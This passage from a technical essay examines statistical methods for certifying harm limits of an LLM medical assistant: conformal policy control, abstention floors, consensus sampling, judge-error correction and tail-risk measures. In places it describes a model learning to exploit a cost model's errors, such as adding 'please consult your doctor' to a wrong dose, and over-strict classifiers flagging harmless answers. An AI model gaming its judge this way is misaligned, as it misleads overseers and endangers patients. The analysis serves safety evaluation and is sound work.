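π_β(y | x) ∝ min(π₁(y | x), β · π₀(y | x))

The cap β is unrelated to the weight β in RLHF. Suppose the baseline gives a certain answer about chest pain 1% of the time and the optimised model gives it 30% of the time. With β = 5, its probability drops to 5%. The method then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. A very large β leaves the optimised model unchanged. If β is very small, every answer hits the cap and rescaling gives back the baseline.

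To choose β, the owner needs an estimate of the capped model's harm, but she only has labelled answers from the baseline. The method reweights them. If the capped model would give an answer three times as often as the baseline does, that answer counts three times:

wᵢ = π_β(yᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The condition for a given β then looks much like the one for a filter:

(w₁L₁ + … + wₙLₙ + w_max · B) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + w_max) ≤ α

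B is the largest possible loss, which is 1 for a yes-or-no label. The next patient's answer again counts as harmful. Nobody knows which answer it will be, so it gets the largest weight any answer could have, w_max.

The search tests a grid of β values in increasing order, starting with a small one, where the capped model is close to the baseline. It stops at the first value that fails the condition and keeps the last one that passed. Taking the largest passing β from the whole grid would favour values that passed by chance, as in the search over many models that Thomas and colleagues rejected. If no value passes, the clinic keeps using the baseline.

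With β fixed, the assistant answers by rejection sampling. The optimised model drafts an answer, and the system keeps it with probability

min(1, β · π₀(y | x) / π₁(y | x))

or throws it away and asks for another draft. In the chest pain example it keeps the answer one time in six. Nobody has to retrain either model, and if the owner changes her harm limit she only has to repeat the search for β.

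### The theorem and its stability term

For conformal policy control, Prinster and colleagues prove that

E[L for the next patient] ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε

Here ε is the average proportional change in the chosen β when one calibration example replaces another. This term matters little when the limit is loose, but it could greatly weaken the guarantee when the limit is strict. With B = 1 and α = 0.001, the second term is almost exactly ε. If swapping a single example changes β by 1% on average, the guarantee weakens from 1 harmful answer in 1,000 to about 11 in 1,000. At a limit of 20%, the same 1% would raise the bound only to 20.8%. Strict limits may also make ε itself larger, because the choice of β then depends on a few harmful calibration answers.

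The theorem assumes exact weights, but in practice the weights are partly approximate. When the calibration data come from several rounds of deployment, each with a different model, the exact weights require a sum over every order in which the data could have arrived. This takes far too much computation, so the researchers treat the earlier models as a single mixture. They also estimate w_max as the largest weight in a sample of answers and use samples to estimate the constant that rescales the probabilities. A clinic that calibrates once, on answers from its baseline alone, wouldn't need the mixture but would still need the other two estimates, and the rescaling constant differs from one question to the next. The estimate of w_max is more worrying because a sample can easily miss the answer with the largest weight.

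The method also assumes that the baseline model's true harm is within α, and the clinic's owner has no such model yet. She would first have to put one through a safety test like that of HC-RLHF, at the same limit of 1 in 1,000. A model that answers almost every question with "please phone the clinic" would pass, but it would be useless as a baseline. The method can raise the probability of any other answer only to a modest multiple of the baseline's, so those answers would still be very rare.

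### What the experiments covered

The paper's abstract mentions natural language question answering, and one experiment uses medical questions, but it tested the generalised threshold method rather than conformal policy control. The researchers took stored answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2022–23, to medical questions in a public collection called MedLFQA. GPT-4o had split each answer into claims, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had checked each claim against a reference answer. The method deleted every claim whose confidence score fell below a threshold, aiming to keep the average share of false claims among those left within a limit. The researchers tried twenty limits between 0.5% and 10%, each on 25 random splits of the data.

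The share of false claims stayed at or below the limit throughout. The method also kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives, and often many more. One alternative, Learn Then Test, is more cautious partly because it offers a stronger, high-probability guarantee. The result is good evidence that a threshold set on calibration data can control an error rate on similar questions. It is weaker evidence about medicine, because the same model wrote and checked the answers, and some of the reference answers also came from language models. The clinic's owner also worries more about other kinds of error than about a false claim on the history of aspirin.

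The researchers tested conformal policy control itself on two other kinds of problem. In one, a statistical model chose which records to collect next from three tables of data, while keeping the risk of choosing forbidden records at or below 20%. In the other, a transformer with 14 million weights wrote strings of 32 symbols, which were scored by an artificial function that imitates protein design. Some pairs of neighbouring symbols made a string infeasible, much as some protein sequences can't be produced in a laboratory. The researchers trained the safe baseline on strings from an earlier search, then improved the model over 20 rounds with direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains on preferences without a separate reward model. The preferences came from the artificial function, not from people.

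Without control, infeasible strings soon made up more than 80% of the model's output. With control, the researchers could set that share through α. When the limit was above 60%, the controlled models found slightly better strings than the uncontrolled one, probably because they wasted fewer attempts. The method succeeded on a hard case, since the researchers deliberately chose a training method known to produce many infeasible strings. But a program could check each string exactly, and a 60% failure rate was acceptable. Neither this experiment nor the medical one measured harmful chat after training on human feedback.

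### The trouble with long answers

Whether the method would work for the clinic's assistant depends heavily on how long its answers are. The reasoning below is based on arithmetic rather than experimental results.

A language model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for each token, a word or piece of a word. The ratio between two models' probabilities for an answer is therefore the product of their ratios for each token. Suppose the optimised model makes each token of its typical answer about 5% more likely than the baseline does, or e^0.05 times as likely. Over the 32 symbols of the protein-like strings, the ratio is e^1.6, or about 5. Over a 200-token answer to a patient, the same per-token difference gives a ratio of e^10, or about 22,000.

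The first difficulty is that the condition restricts how large the weights can be. They average about 1, so with 10,000 calibration answers they add up to about 10,000. At a limit of 1 in 1,000, the term for the next patient then breaks the condition as soon as w_max exceeds about 10, even if every calibration answer was harmless. The regulated assistant therefore could not give any answer more than about ten times as often as the baseline does. An answer that the optimised model gives 22,000 times as often would almost disappear, and most of what the optimisation had achieved would be lost. To allow a ratio of 22,000, the owner would need about 22 million labelled answers, all of them harmless. Even then the estimate could be poor, because the baseline would have written very few answers like the optimised model's, and those few would have most of the total weight.

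Holding w_max to 10 would also make sampling inefficient, because the system would keep at most 1 in 2,200 of the optimised model's typical drafts. The system could instead draw drafts from the baseline, as Prinster and colleagues recommend when β is small. It would then need only about ten drafts per answer, but the assistant's answers would be close to the baseline's.

The problem is worse for models that write out long reasoning before they answer, because the sequence to be compared can run to thousands of tokens. A clinic that rents its assistant over the internet may not have access to the probabilities. The method looks more promising for short outputs, for an optimised model that remains very close to its baseline, and for limits well above 1 in 1,000.

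### How much a model must decline to answer

Withholding answers needs no likelihood ratios and works with a rented model. The drawback is that some questions go unanswered, and a given harm limit requires a minimum rate of abstention. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) gives this minimum in a form that a user can check before doing anything else.

Let μ be the model's error rate when it answers everything, and let p be the share of answers that users see. Errors among the answers shown may add up to at most αp. The withheld answers, a share of 1 − p, could at best all have been errors. So

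μ ≤ αp + (1 − p)

and therefore

abstention = 1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

No statistical method, confidence score or amount of extra data can get below this floor. The only options are to lower the floor by using a model that makes fewer errors, or to accept a higher limit.

Kotte measured error rates for six open models of 3 to 72 billion weights. The tasks were extracting names from text, filling in structured records, answering factual questions and choosing between given answers. With a limit of 10%, the floor falls as models grow, but remains high on hard tasks:

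| Task and model size | Error rate when answering everything | Minimum abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Names in news text (CoNLL), 3 billion | 42% | 35.6% |
| Names in news text (CoNLL), 72 billion | 24% | 15.6% |
| Humanities exam questions (MMLU), 72 billion | 17% | 7.8% |
| Open factual questions (NQ Open), 72 billion | 70% | 66.7% |

The last two floors come from putting Kotte's error rates into the formula. The models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones would probably make fewer errors, which would change μ but not the formula.

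For rare harms, the floor on abstentions is low. If the clinic's assistant gives a harmful answer to 1% of questions, it must abstain on only 0.9% of questions to meet a limit of 1 in 1,000. But that assumes a confidence score that identifies harmful answers perfectly. If the score instead catches 95% of the harmful answers and also flags 20% of the harmless ones, the assistant would meet the limit but decline about 21% of all questions. The quality of the score therefore matters far more to the clinic than the floor does.

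Kotte's results suggest that scores are the weak point more generally. The best general-purpose score was self-consistency, which checks whether a model gives the same answer when asked several times. It ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 60% to 82% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. Scores based on the model's own token probabilities were often close to guessing, except on the structured records.

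Of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and limit, with limits of 20% or lower, the method could certify only 51 to 80, depending on the statistical bound. Kotte attributes the low number to base error rates far above the limits, but they explain only part of it. A floor of 36% would still leave 64% of the questions answered, so when no threshold could be certified, either the scores didn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough or there was too little data. In the main run, no certified combination exceeded its limit on the test data. Over five random splits, one out of 261 to 409 did.

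The paper calls its method conformal risk control, but its guarantee is the high-probability kind, with δ = 10%. A reader can't tell from the name alone whether a certificate's limit holds on average over calibrations or with a stated probability, and has to check whether the certificate gives a δ.

### Testing each question separately

All of these guarantees average over questions, so an assistant could stay within a limit of 1 harmful answer in 1,000 and still give a harmful answer every time somebody asks about one particular drug. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) proposes testing each question as it comes in.

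The model answers the same question again and again, with some randomness in its choice of words, and an automatic verifier marks each answer as valid or invalid. After n answers, the algorithm puts a margin on either side of the share of invalid ones:

rₙ = √( ln(2 · log₂(2n) / δ) / 2n )

As with the sequential bets, the algorithm can check the result after every answer. If the share plus the margin is within the limit, the model generates one more answer for the user. The system declines to answer if the share minus the margin is over the limit, or if it reaches its maximum number of samples without a decision.

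Mohandas tried this with Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, on short factual questions. The limit was 40% invalid answers, with δ = 5% and at most 40 samples per question. The system answered all the easy questions after an average of 9.3 samples and half the medium ones after an average of 14.7. It declined all the hard ones, such as questions about future events, after an average of 6.1 samples.

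The reported averages of 9.3 and 6.1 samples are too low to fit the formula. At a limit of 40%, the algorithm needs at least 17 samples to approve a question, even if every answer is valid, and at least 7 to reject one, even if every answer is invalid. Either the program used a narrower margin than the paper describes or the table is wrong, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the guarantee holds.

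The clinic's limit is also 400 times stricter. By the same formula, the assistant would have to write about 3.4 million answers to one patient's question, all of them valid, before it could reply. Most of that number comes from a margin that is poorly suited to rare events. The betting test described for the safety test would need about 6,000 answers, which is still far too many when a patient is waiting for a reply about chest pain.

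A clinic with a good automatic verifier also has no obvious reason to use the sequential test, because it could run the verifier on the one answer it is about to send and withhold it if it fails. With the sequential test, the clinic sends an answer that the verifier hasn't checked and relies on the share of valid answers among earlier ones. Both approaches depend entirely on the verifier being right, but the direct check needs only one answer. Testing each question sequentially makes more sense when the verifier is too slow or expensive to use during a conversation, for example when a doctor reviews many answers to a few common questions in advance.

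### Agreement between several models

The last approach needs no judge while the assistant is answering. In consensus sampling, by Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, several models have to find an answer reasonably likely before the user sees it. The user supplies k models and chooses a number s of them that she is prepared to assume are safe, without having to know which ones. A randomly chosen model drafts an answer y, and the system accepts it with probability

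(average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give to y) / (average of all k probabilities)

If it rejects the draft, it tries again, up to R times, and then abstains.

Suppose the clinic uses three models and takes s = 2. If all three give an answer the same probability, the system always accepts it. If they give it 3%, 1% and 1%, the system accepts it 60% of the time. If only one model could produce the answer, the average of the two lowest probabilities is zero, and the patient never sees the answer. A single tampered-with model therefore can't get a harmful answer through on its own.

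Under the acceptance rule, the chance that the system drafts and accepts a given answer in any one round equals the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it. This is no more than the average over any s of the models, including the s safest. Over R rounds, the chance of a harmful answer is therefore at most R times the average harm rate of the s safest models. If the two safest models each give a harmful answer to 1 question in 10,000, the chance over ten rounds is at most 1 in 1,000, which meets the clinic's limit.

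But somebody still has to establish that two of the models are that safe, because the bound depends on it. If all three learned the same wrong dose from the same web pages, they will all give it and the system will pass it on to the user. A follow-up paper, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), says consensus sampling gives partial control over risk. It proposes a variant that tracks acceptance probabilities after failed rounds and identifies models that are unsafe to sample from on particular tasks.

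The system can also reject too many long answers. Suppose there are two models, with s = 1, and one drafts a 200-token answer to which it assigns 22,000 times the probability that the other does. The system accepts that draft about once in 11,000 tries. If most drafts are like this and the system allows ten rounds, it will almost always tell the patient to phone the clinic, even when both models would have given her the same advice in different words.

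## Turning harm into a number

Every bound so far limits a measurement. The safety test shows that the harm measure g is probably zero or less, and a conformal threshold limits the average of a judge's labels. The clinic's owner wants to limit how often her assistant actually harms patients, so the certificate is useful to her only if the measurement closely tracks that harm. More test data can't establish that it does, because the data consist of the same measurements.

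Measuring harm was hardly a problem in the 2019 experiments, because any two good meters will roughly agree on a patient's blood sugar. The harm in a written answer is harder to measure because it depends on what the answer means, who reads it and what the reader does next.

### Three answers that are hard to label

Suppose a patient asks how much paracetamol she can take in a day, and the assistant replies that adults can take up to 4 grams. This is correct for most adults, but it could be dangerous for someone with severe liver disease, and the patient hasn't mentioned hers. The same answer can therefore be harmless to one reader and harmful to another. Statistical methods for LLM judges usually exclude this case by assuming that the question and answer together determine the correct label, as in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Noisy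 but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026). If 1 in 200 of the people who ask this question have severe liver disease, the answer endangers 0.5% of its readers, but a yes-or-no label can only mark it as harmful for all of them or for none.

The clinic could add the patient's record to the prompt, or it could judge answers by a standard of care, such as whether the assistant asked or warned about liver disease. A judge can check that from the text, but the certificate would then limit departures from the standard rather than injuries.

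A second patient asks which painkillers are dangerous to combine. The answer protects nearly everyone who reads it, but it also helps the rare reader who is planning an overdose. Since both readers see the same text, a judge needs a rule for such answers. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* labels an answer unsafe if it contains information that could assist malicious use, whatever the user's intent. Applied strictly, this rule would count many ordinary drug warnings as harmful, so a clinic that adopted it would be certifying something quite different from patient safety.

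In the third case, somebody asks on different days how pharmacies verify prescriptions, what a clinic's letterhead usually includes and what quantity of a strong painkiller doctors normally prescribe. Each answer is harmless, but together they help someone forge a prescription. A judge that scores one answer at a time will correctly label all three harmless. To detect the attempted forgery, the clinic would have to measure harm per user or per conversation, and its test data would have to be whole conversations. Even that would fail if the forger used several accounts.

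### Scores without a zero

HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF measure harm with a cost model trained on comparisons, and its scores have no natural zero, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt. If we add any number b(x) to the scores of all answers to prompt x, with a different number for each prompt, the predictions stay the same:

σ([C(x, y) + b(x)] − [C(x, y′) + b(x)]) = σ(C(x, y) − C(x, y′))

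Suppose the cost model scores a dangerous answer about a dose at 3 and a good answer at −1. It predicts that annotators will call the first one more harmful 98% of the time. If we subtract 5 from both, the scores become −2 and −6. The prediction is still 98%, because it depends only on the difference between the scores, but the dangerous answer is now on the safe side of zero. Comparisons alone can't show which version is right. Du and colleagues use the same cancellation in training. The part of the reward that is hardest to compute depends only on the prompt, so it drops out of every comparison.

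In practice one neural network scores all the prompts, so b(x) probably won't vary randomly from prompt to prompt, but the comparisons still don't determine it. If the network's last layer adds a constant, that constant also cancels, so training on the comparisons leaves it at its starting value.

The size of the gap between two answers' scores reflects how consistently annotators choose one over the other, not how much worse one is. Nearly everyone will agree that a rude reply about opening hours is worse than a polite one, so the gap is large. If annotators are evenly split over which of two dangerous doses is worse, the gap is zero.

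Safe RLHF deals with the missing zero by adding two terms to the cost model's training loss:

−log σ(C(x, y⁺) − C(x, y⁻)) − log σ(s⁺ · C(x, y⁺)) − log σ(s⁻ · C(x, y⁻))

Here y⁺ is the more harmful answer of the pair. The sign s is +1 for an answer that annotators labelled harmful and −1 for one they labelled harmless. The first term is the usual comparison between the two answers. The other two use these labels to push the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it.

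Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out of HC-RLHF, saying that they artificially raise the scores of harmful answers and lower those of harmless ones. The terms do widen the gap, but they are also the only part of the loss that gives zero a meaning. Without them, adding 3 to every score would give an equally good cost model. A language model with an average cost of −1 would then average 2 and fail the test at τ = 0, although its answers were the same. HC-RLHF's proof still holds, since it concerns the average of C whatever C measures. But the owner can't choose τ the way a university can choose a gap in grade points, because she can't know what −4 or −12 would mean for her patients.

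Yes-or-no labels can give the scores a meaning after training. Du and colleagues assume that an annotator calls an answer unsafe with probability σ(c), where c is its true cost. A cost of zero means that annotators are evenly split, and an answer that 1 annotator in 1,000 would call unsafe has a cost of about −6.9. Their algorithm asks several people about each sampled answer, converts the share who say "unsafe" back into a cost and averages the results. If ten people all call an answer safe, the conversion gives minus infinity, so the algorithm needs a large panel for every answer. Du and colleagues used it only in their theory. In their experiments, they either fixed the weight λ by hand or adjusted it with an existing cost model.

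### Labelling answers one at a time

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* trains its cost model without comparisons. The researchers retrained the last six layers of Llama-2-7B-chat, a language model with 7 billion weights, on 2,500 prompts and answers, each labelled safe or unsafe. The resulting classifier gives a score between 0 and 1. This is a sensible way to get an absolute scale, though the paper's theoretical case against Safe RLHF's cost model is weaker than it looks.

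That case rests on a small example with two safe answers, one slightly worse than the other. Comparisons push the worse answer's score up, while its "safe" label pushes it down. With about five answers in the data, the comparisons outweigh the label, and the worse answer scores 0.1, on the unsafe side of zero, though it is safe. But the calculation holds the better answer's score fixed at −0.9. If that score can fall too, both answers can be well below zero and still be in the right order, and the conflict disappears. A second example, meant to show that Safe RLHF's loss heavily penalises a correct scoring, puts the safe answer in the harmful answer's place in the formula. Correcting this makes the penalty small.

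The experimental case is stronger. The researchers generated 1,000 answers with a Safe RLHF model. The new classifier classified 786 as safe, and human experts agreed that 714 of those were. Safe RLHF's own cost model classified only 94 as safe, of which the experts confirmed 86. It therefore gave at least 628 harmless answers scores on the harmful side of zero, even though it was trained with the two extra terms.

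The paper attributes such errors to keywords. In one example, a user asks how a character in a novel might pick a lock, and the answer advises calling a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model scored this as unsafe, while the new classifier gave it 0.05. The two were also compared on XSTest, a public set of 450 prompts that mixes harmless questions containing alarming words with harmful ones. On two sets of answers, the cost model scored 0.07 and 0.32, the new classifier 0.91 and 0.96, and human judges 0.89 and 0.92. A misplaced zero point in the cost model could produce the same pattern, because nearly every answer would be scored as unsafe whatever words it contained.

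A list of forbidden words is an even cruder way to judge harm. It would flag "an overdose can kill you, call an ambulance" and pass "take two tablets every hour". A model trained against such a list can satisfy it by using synonyms. A list does work when the words themselves are the harm, as with other patients' names or, in an example from Du and colleagues, material that a school's assistant must avoid because the course hasn't covered it yet. A program can then check the limit almost as reliably as a meter measures blood sugar.

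*Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports about 92% agreement with human safety judgements. This seems to be the share of the classifier's "safe" verdicts that experts confirmed (1,556 of 1,684 across two sets of answers). Roughly 1 in 13 of the answers the classifier passed was therefore harmful. The comparison gives no expert verdicts on the 316 answers the classifier flagged, so we can't tell what share of all the harmful answers it caught. The agreement figure also depends on how common harmful answers are. If only 1 answer in 1,000 is harmful, a judge that calls everything safe will be right 99.9% of the time. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the same warning about judges that accept most answers.

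An absolute score still isn't the probability of harm at the clinic, because it depends on how common harm was in the classifier's training examples. Suppose half of those examples were harmful, and a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of harm among examples like them. At the clinic, where harmful answers are about 1,000 times rarer than harmless ones, the same score would mean a chance of about 0.9%. The owner therefore can't use the average score as a harm rate. She can instead use the classifier to sort answers into harmful and harmless, and then measure how often it is wrong.

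### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose the assistant gives 100,000 answers, of which 100 (0.1%) are harmful. The judge misses 20% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It therefore flags 80 of the 100 harmful answers and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, or 1,079 in total. The reported harm rate is about 1.08%, nearly eleven times the true rate, and 93% of the flags are false alarms.

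An assistant that did no harm at all would still have a reported rate of 1%, and one with twice the permitted harm would have a rate of 1.16%. The owner can't simply compare these figures with her limit of 0.1%, but she can correct them. Let s be the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, f the share of harmless answers that it flags, and p the share of all answers that it flags. Then

p = s · h + f · (1 − h)

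where h is the true harm rate, and therefore

h = (p − f) / (s − f)

With the numbers above, the formula gives (1.079% − 1%) / (80% − 1%) = 0.1%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues apply it to language models used as judges.

To use it, the owner has to know s and f, which means having people label a set of answers that the judge has also labelled. Small errors in f matter a great deal. If she estimates f at 0.9% when it is really 1%, the corrected harm rate comes out at 0.23%. If she estimates it at 1.1%, the corrected rate is below zero, and she might certify an assistant that is over the limit. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

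[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − h)² · f(1 − f)/m₀ + h² · s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

The judge labels n answers, and people label m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful ones. The judge's labels are cheap, so the owner can collect enough of them to make the first term tiny. The other two terms remain however many answers the judge labels, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* also points out. For the clinic, the middle term dominates. Even with 10,000 harmless answers labelled by people, that term alone gives a standard error of 0.13 percentage points, which is more than the limit.

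Feng and colleagues use the same idea to test a user's limit. They convert the harm limit α into a limit on the share of flagged answers, f + (s − f) · α, which is 1.079% for the clinic. They then subtract a margin for the uncertainty in all three terms and certify the model if its flagged share is below the result. The flagged shares of a perfectly harmless assistant and one at the limit differ by only 0.079 percentage points. By their formula, with δ = 5%, people would have to label about 43,000 harmless answers for a perfectly harmless assistant to have an even chance of passing. The betting test described for HC-RLHF would certify the same assistant after about 6,000 human labels, without a judge.

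Lee and colleagues derive a general condition for when a corrected judge is better than using the same human labels directly in the test. The clinic's judge falls short of this condition by a factor of about 16, even if it labels an unlimited number of answers. To meet the condition while still missing 20% of harmful answers, the judge could wrongly flag only about 1 in 2,100 harmless answers.

Correction works much better when the outcome being measured is common. Lee and colleagues estimated how often people preferred each of six chatbots on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers. The correction removed most of the judge's bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true value in 95% to 99% of trials. But none of the seven judges they examined there beat direct human labelling, though one did on an easier benchmark.

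Feng and colleagues ran a simulation with a limit of 25%, using 100 human labels and 10,000 from the judge. Their procedure kept wrongful certificates within the chosen 5%. Results on answers from Alpaca-7B, judged for safety by two Llama models, broadly agreed with their theory. In the abstract, they claim to control errors for any sample size, but their theorem adds an error term that shrinks only as the data grow. They say the approximation may be poor for rare failures, as in the clinic's case.

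These corrections all assume that s and f are the same in use as in the labelled set. This is hard to ensure for s. A random sample of 100,000 answers contains only about 100 harmful ones, so a developer will probably collect harmful examples some other way, and these may be more obvious than the assistant's real mistakes. Suppose the judge catches 80% of the collected examples but only 40% of the real ones. An assistant with a harm rate of 0.2% would then have a corrected rate of just under 0.1% and appear to be within the limit.

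A judge's error rates also depend on which model it is judging. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges mark two language models' answers to exam questions. The difference s − f is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. The judge Gemma 4 31B scored 0.53 on biology answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 on those from Gemma 3 12B. When the same correction was used for both models, the comparison could show with high confidence that the worse model was better. The experiment tested correctness, not harm, but a clinic runs the same risk if it measures its judge's error rates on last year's assistant and uses them to correct the results for this year's.

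### Training against the judge

HC-RLHF trains the language model to get lower scores from a cost model, then uses the same cost model in the safety test to score responses to new prompts. The test can detect whether the language model has merely memorised good answers to the old prompts, but not whether it has learned to exploit the cost model's mistakes, because the cost model makes the same mistakes on the new prompts.

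We can write the score as true harm plus an error:

C(x, y) = H(x, y) + e(x, y)

Training can lower C by reducing the harm or by finding answers whose harm the cost model underestimates. If the model gives too low a cost to any answer that ends with "please consult your doctor", the assistant may learn to add that sentence to an answer that gives a wrong dose. The safety test puts a valid upper bound on the average of H + e, which could be well below the average of H. This problem didn't arise with the insulin algorithm because it couldn't choose doses that made the meter read wrongly.

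Suppose a system writes 16 answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the lowest harm score, which is the sum of the answer's true harm and an error. If true harm and error vary independently, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the chosen answer scores on average 2.5 points below a typical answer, but its true harm is only 1.25 points lower. The other 1.25 points are error. A test on new prompts that used the same scoring would not reveal this, because it would show the full 2.5 points again.

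The appendix to *Certifiable Safe RLHF* shows this problem in theory. It gives an upper limit on how far the system's choices can stray from those it would make with perfect scores. When the reward and cost models are imperfect, that limit rises with the number of answers to choose from. The paper notes that Aminian and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both observed in 2025 that choosing from more answers can stop helping when the reward model is imperfect. Because the appendix gives only an upper limit, the effect in practice could be much smaller.

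Some experimental results are reassuring. Chittepu and colleagues used a judge they call GPT-4, which played no part in training HC-RLHF, to compare the 3-billion-weight Llama model's answers before human-feedback training with its answers after HC-RLHF. For harmlessness, the judge preferred the HC-RLHF answers on 85 of 100 prompts and the earlier ones on 7, so training against the cost model improved the answers in another judge's view too. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, experts rejected 6% of the classifier's "safe" verdicts on answers from the model trained against it, compared with 9% on answers from the Safe RLHF model. If training had heavily exploited the classifier's errors, that share should have risen. But the newly trained model may have produced less harm in total, which would lower the share even if the classifier missed more of what remained. Neither result shows how far off the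 certified number is.

The natural remedy is to train with one judge and certify with another. In the example with 16 answers, a second judge whose errors were unrelated to the first's would measure the true improvement of 1.25 points. If the correlation between their errors were 0.5, it would measure about 1.9, which is closer to the true value but still too favourable. Judges from different companies can share weaknesses. In Fiedler's biology test, Mistral Large, like the other judge, did much worse on Gemma 3's answers than on Qwen's, with values of 0.09 and 0.38. In one experiment, Du and colleagues separated training from evaluation less fully, adjusting λ with one cost model from the Safe RLHF project and evaluating the result with another, though they also ran an evaluation with GPT-4.

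The second judge also becomes less independent with use. If the developer retrains the assistant each time it fails and keeps the first version that passes, she selects for answers that the second judge rates favorably. Keeping the judge's verdicts secret slows this down, just as keeping results secret helps when a developer reuses test prompts.

Human audits are the better safeguard, and a judge can reduce the number of answers people have to read. In the example with 100,000 answers, doctors could read the 1,079 flagged ones and find the 80 that are harmful, so the judge's false alarms would no longer distort the count. The other 20 harmful answers are among the 98,921 that the judge passed, about 1 in 5,000, and only a large random sample of those would reveal them. Auditors can't skip this sample, because if the model has learned to exploit the judge, the resulting harmful answers will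 be among those the judge passed.

### When the doctors disagree

Doctors also misjudge answers. If a doctor wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless answers, she will report a harm rate of about 0.6% for an assistant whose true rate is exactly at the 0.1% limit. If such mistakes are careless and independent, a majority vote of three doctors cuts the rate of false alarms to less than 1 in 10,000.

Voting doesn't help when the doctors really disagree. Suppose 1% of the assistant's answers are debatable, for example because they advise waiting a day before seeing someone about a mild symptom. Each of three doctors has a 50% chance of calling such an answer harmful, and they agree that everything else is harmless. The measured harm rate then depends on how the clinic combines their labels:

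| An answer counts as harmful if | Measured harm rate |
|---|---|
| All three doctors say so | 0.125% |
| At least two say so | 0.5% |
| At least one says so | 0.875% |

The assistant is the same in every row. More labels would make each figure more precise but would not bring the figures closer together, so somebody has to choose the rule before the test. Lee and colleagues assume that a procedure for settling disagreements already exists. Feng and colleagues say disputed safety labels are an open problem for their method, and warn that any bias in the human labels carries over into the certificate.

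### Harms nobody listed

Disagreement shows up in the data, but if neither the judge nor the doctors recognise a harm, they will all label it harmless and the correction formula will have nothing to correct. A clinic's assistant could do well in all eight risk categories from HC-RLHF's comparison with Safe RLHF and still reassure patients so effectively that some put off an appointment they need. A doctor reading one of those conversations might find every answer reasonable. The harm would appear only in the clinic's records, as later diagnoses, and perhaps only if someone compared patients who used the assistant with patients who didn't.

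The owner can make such gaps smaller. She can ask the doctors whether they would have been willing to send the answer themselves, and if not, why, instead of giving them a list of categories to tick. She can also look at complaints and at what happened to patients after a small supervised trial. If she finds a new kind of harm, she can add it to g, but the old certificate doesn't cover the new definition. If she found the harm by reading the test answers, she also needs new test answers, because she chose the new definition after seeing the old ones.

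## Averages, frequencies and worst cases

Even with a perfect judge, the clinic's owner would have to decide which property of the scores to limit. HC-RLHF limits the average cost, while she wants to limit how often answers are harmful. Suppose 99% of an assistant's answers score −1 and 1% score +50. The average is

0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 50 = −0.49

so the assistant passes a limit of zero, although 1 answer in 100 is severely harmful. That is ten times as many as she accepts.

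### What a limit can apply to

*Value-at-risk* (VaR) and *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) are measures of tail risk from finance. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, apply both to language models. Let Q(q) be the cost that a share q of the answers do not exceed. Then

VaR_β = Q(β)

CVaR_β = 1/(1 − β) · ∫ Q(q) dq, with q running from β to 1

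With β = 0.99, VaR is the cost that 99% of answers stay at or below, and CVaR is the average cost of the worst 1%. These measures can rank two assistants in opposite orders. Assistant A is the one above, and assistant B scores −1 on 97% of its answers and +2 on the other 3%.

| Quantity | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | −0.49 | −0.91 |
| Share of answers above zero | 1% | 3% |
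| VaR at 99% | −1 | 2 |
| CVaR at 99% | 50 | 2 |
| Highest cost | 50 | 2 |

A is better on the share of harmful answers and on VaR, and B is better on everything else. If zero marks the boundary of harm, the owner's limit is a VaR limit, because "at most 1 answer in 1,000 above zero" means the same as VaR_0.999 ≤ 0. This limit treats a needless trip to the clinic and a fatal dose as equally bad. CVaR accounts for severity only if the judge gives graded scores. With yes-or-no labels and a harm rate h below 1 − β, CVaR is h / (1 − β), which is the harm rate rescaled.

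The average does badly in this example because harmless answers have negative costs, which offset the harmful ones. Training could lower the average further by moving the harmless 99% from −1 to −2, and no patient would be any safer. If costs can't fall below zero, nothing can be offset, and then

CVaR_β ≤ E[C] / (1 − β)

so a strict enough limit on the average also limits the tail. The clinic's doctors could supply scores of this kind, for example 0 for a harmless answer, 1 for an unnecessary appointment and 1,000 for a death. A cost model trained on comparisons can't, because the gaps between its scores don't measure severity. CVaR depends heavily on those gaps, while VaR needs only the right order and a correctly placed zero.

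All these quantities pool the answers to different prompts, so the harm rate can be low even if one question always gets a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines an *elicitation probability* for each prompt, which is the chance that the model's answer to that prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. Only a limit on this probability for every prompt protects the few patients who ask the dangerous question.

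Even a low risk on every prompt can add up, because people can ask again. At 0.1% per attempt, someone who repeats a question about 700 times has an even chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Jones and colleagues found that repeated sampling sometimes produces useful instructions even from prompts that the model nearly always refuses.

### Why a model can't promise zero

The strictest limit would allow no harmful answer to any prompt. A language model that samples from its full vocabulary can't meet it. At each step the model gives every token i a score zᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities:

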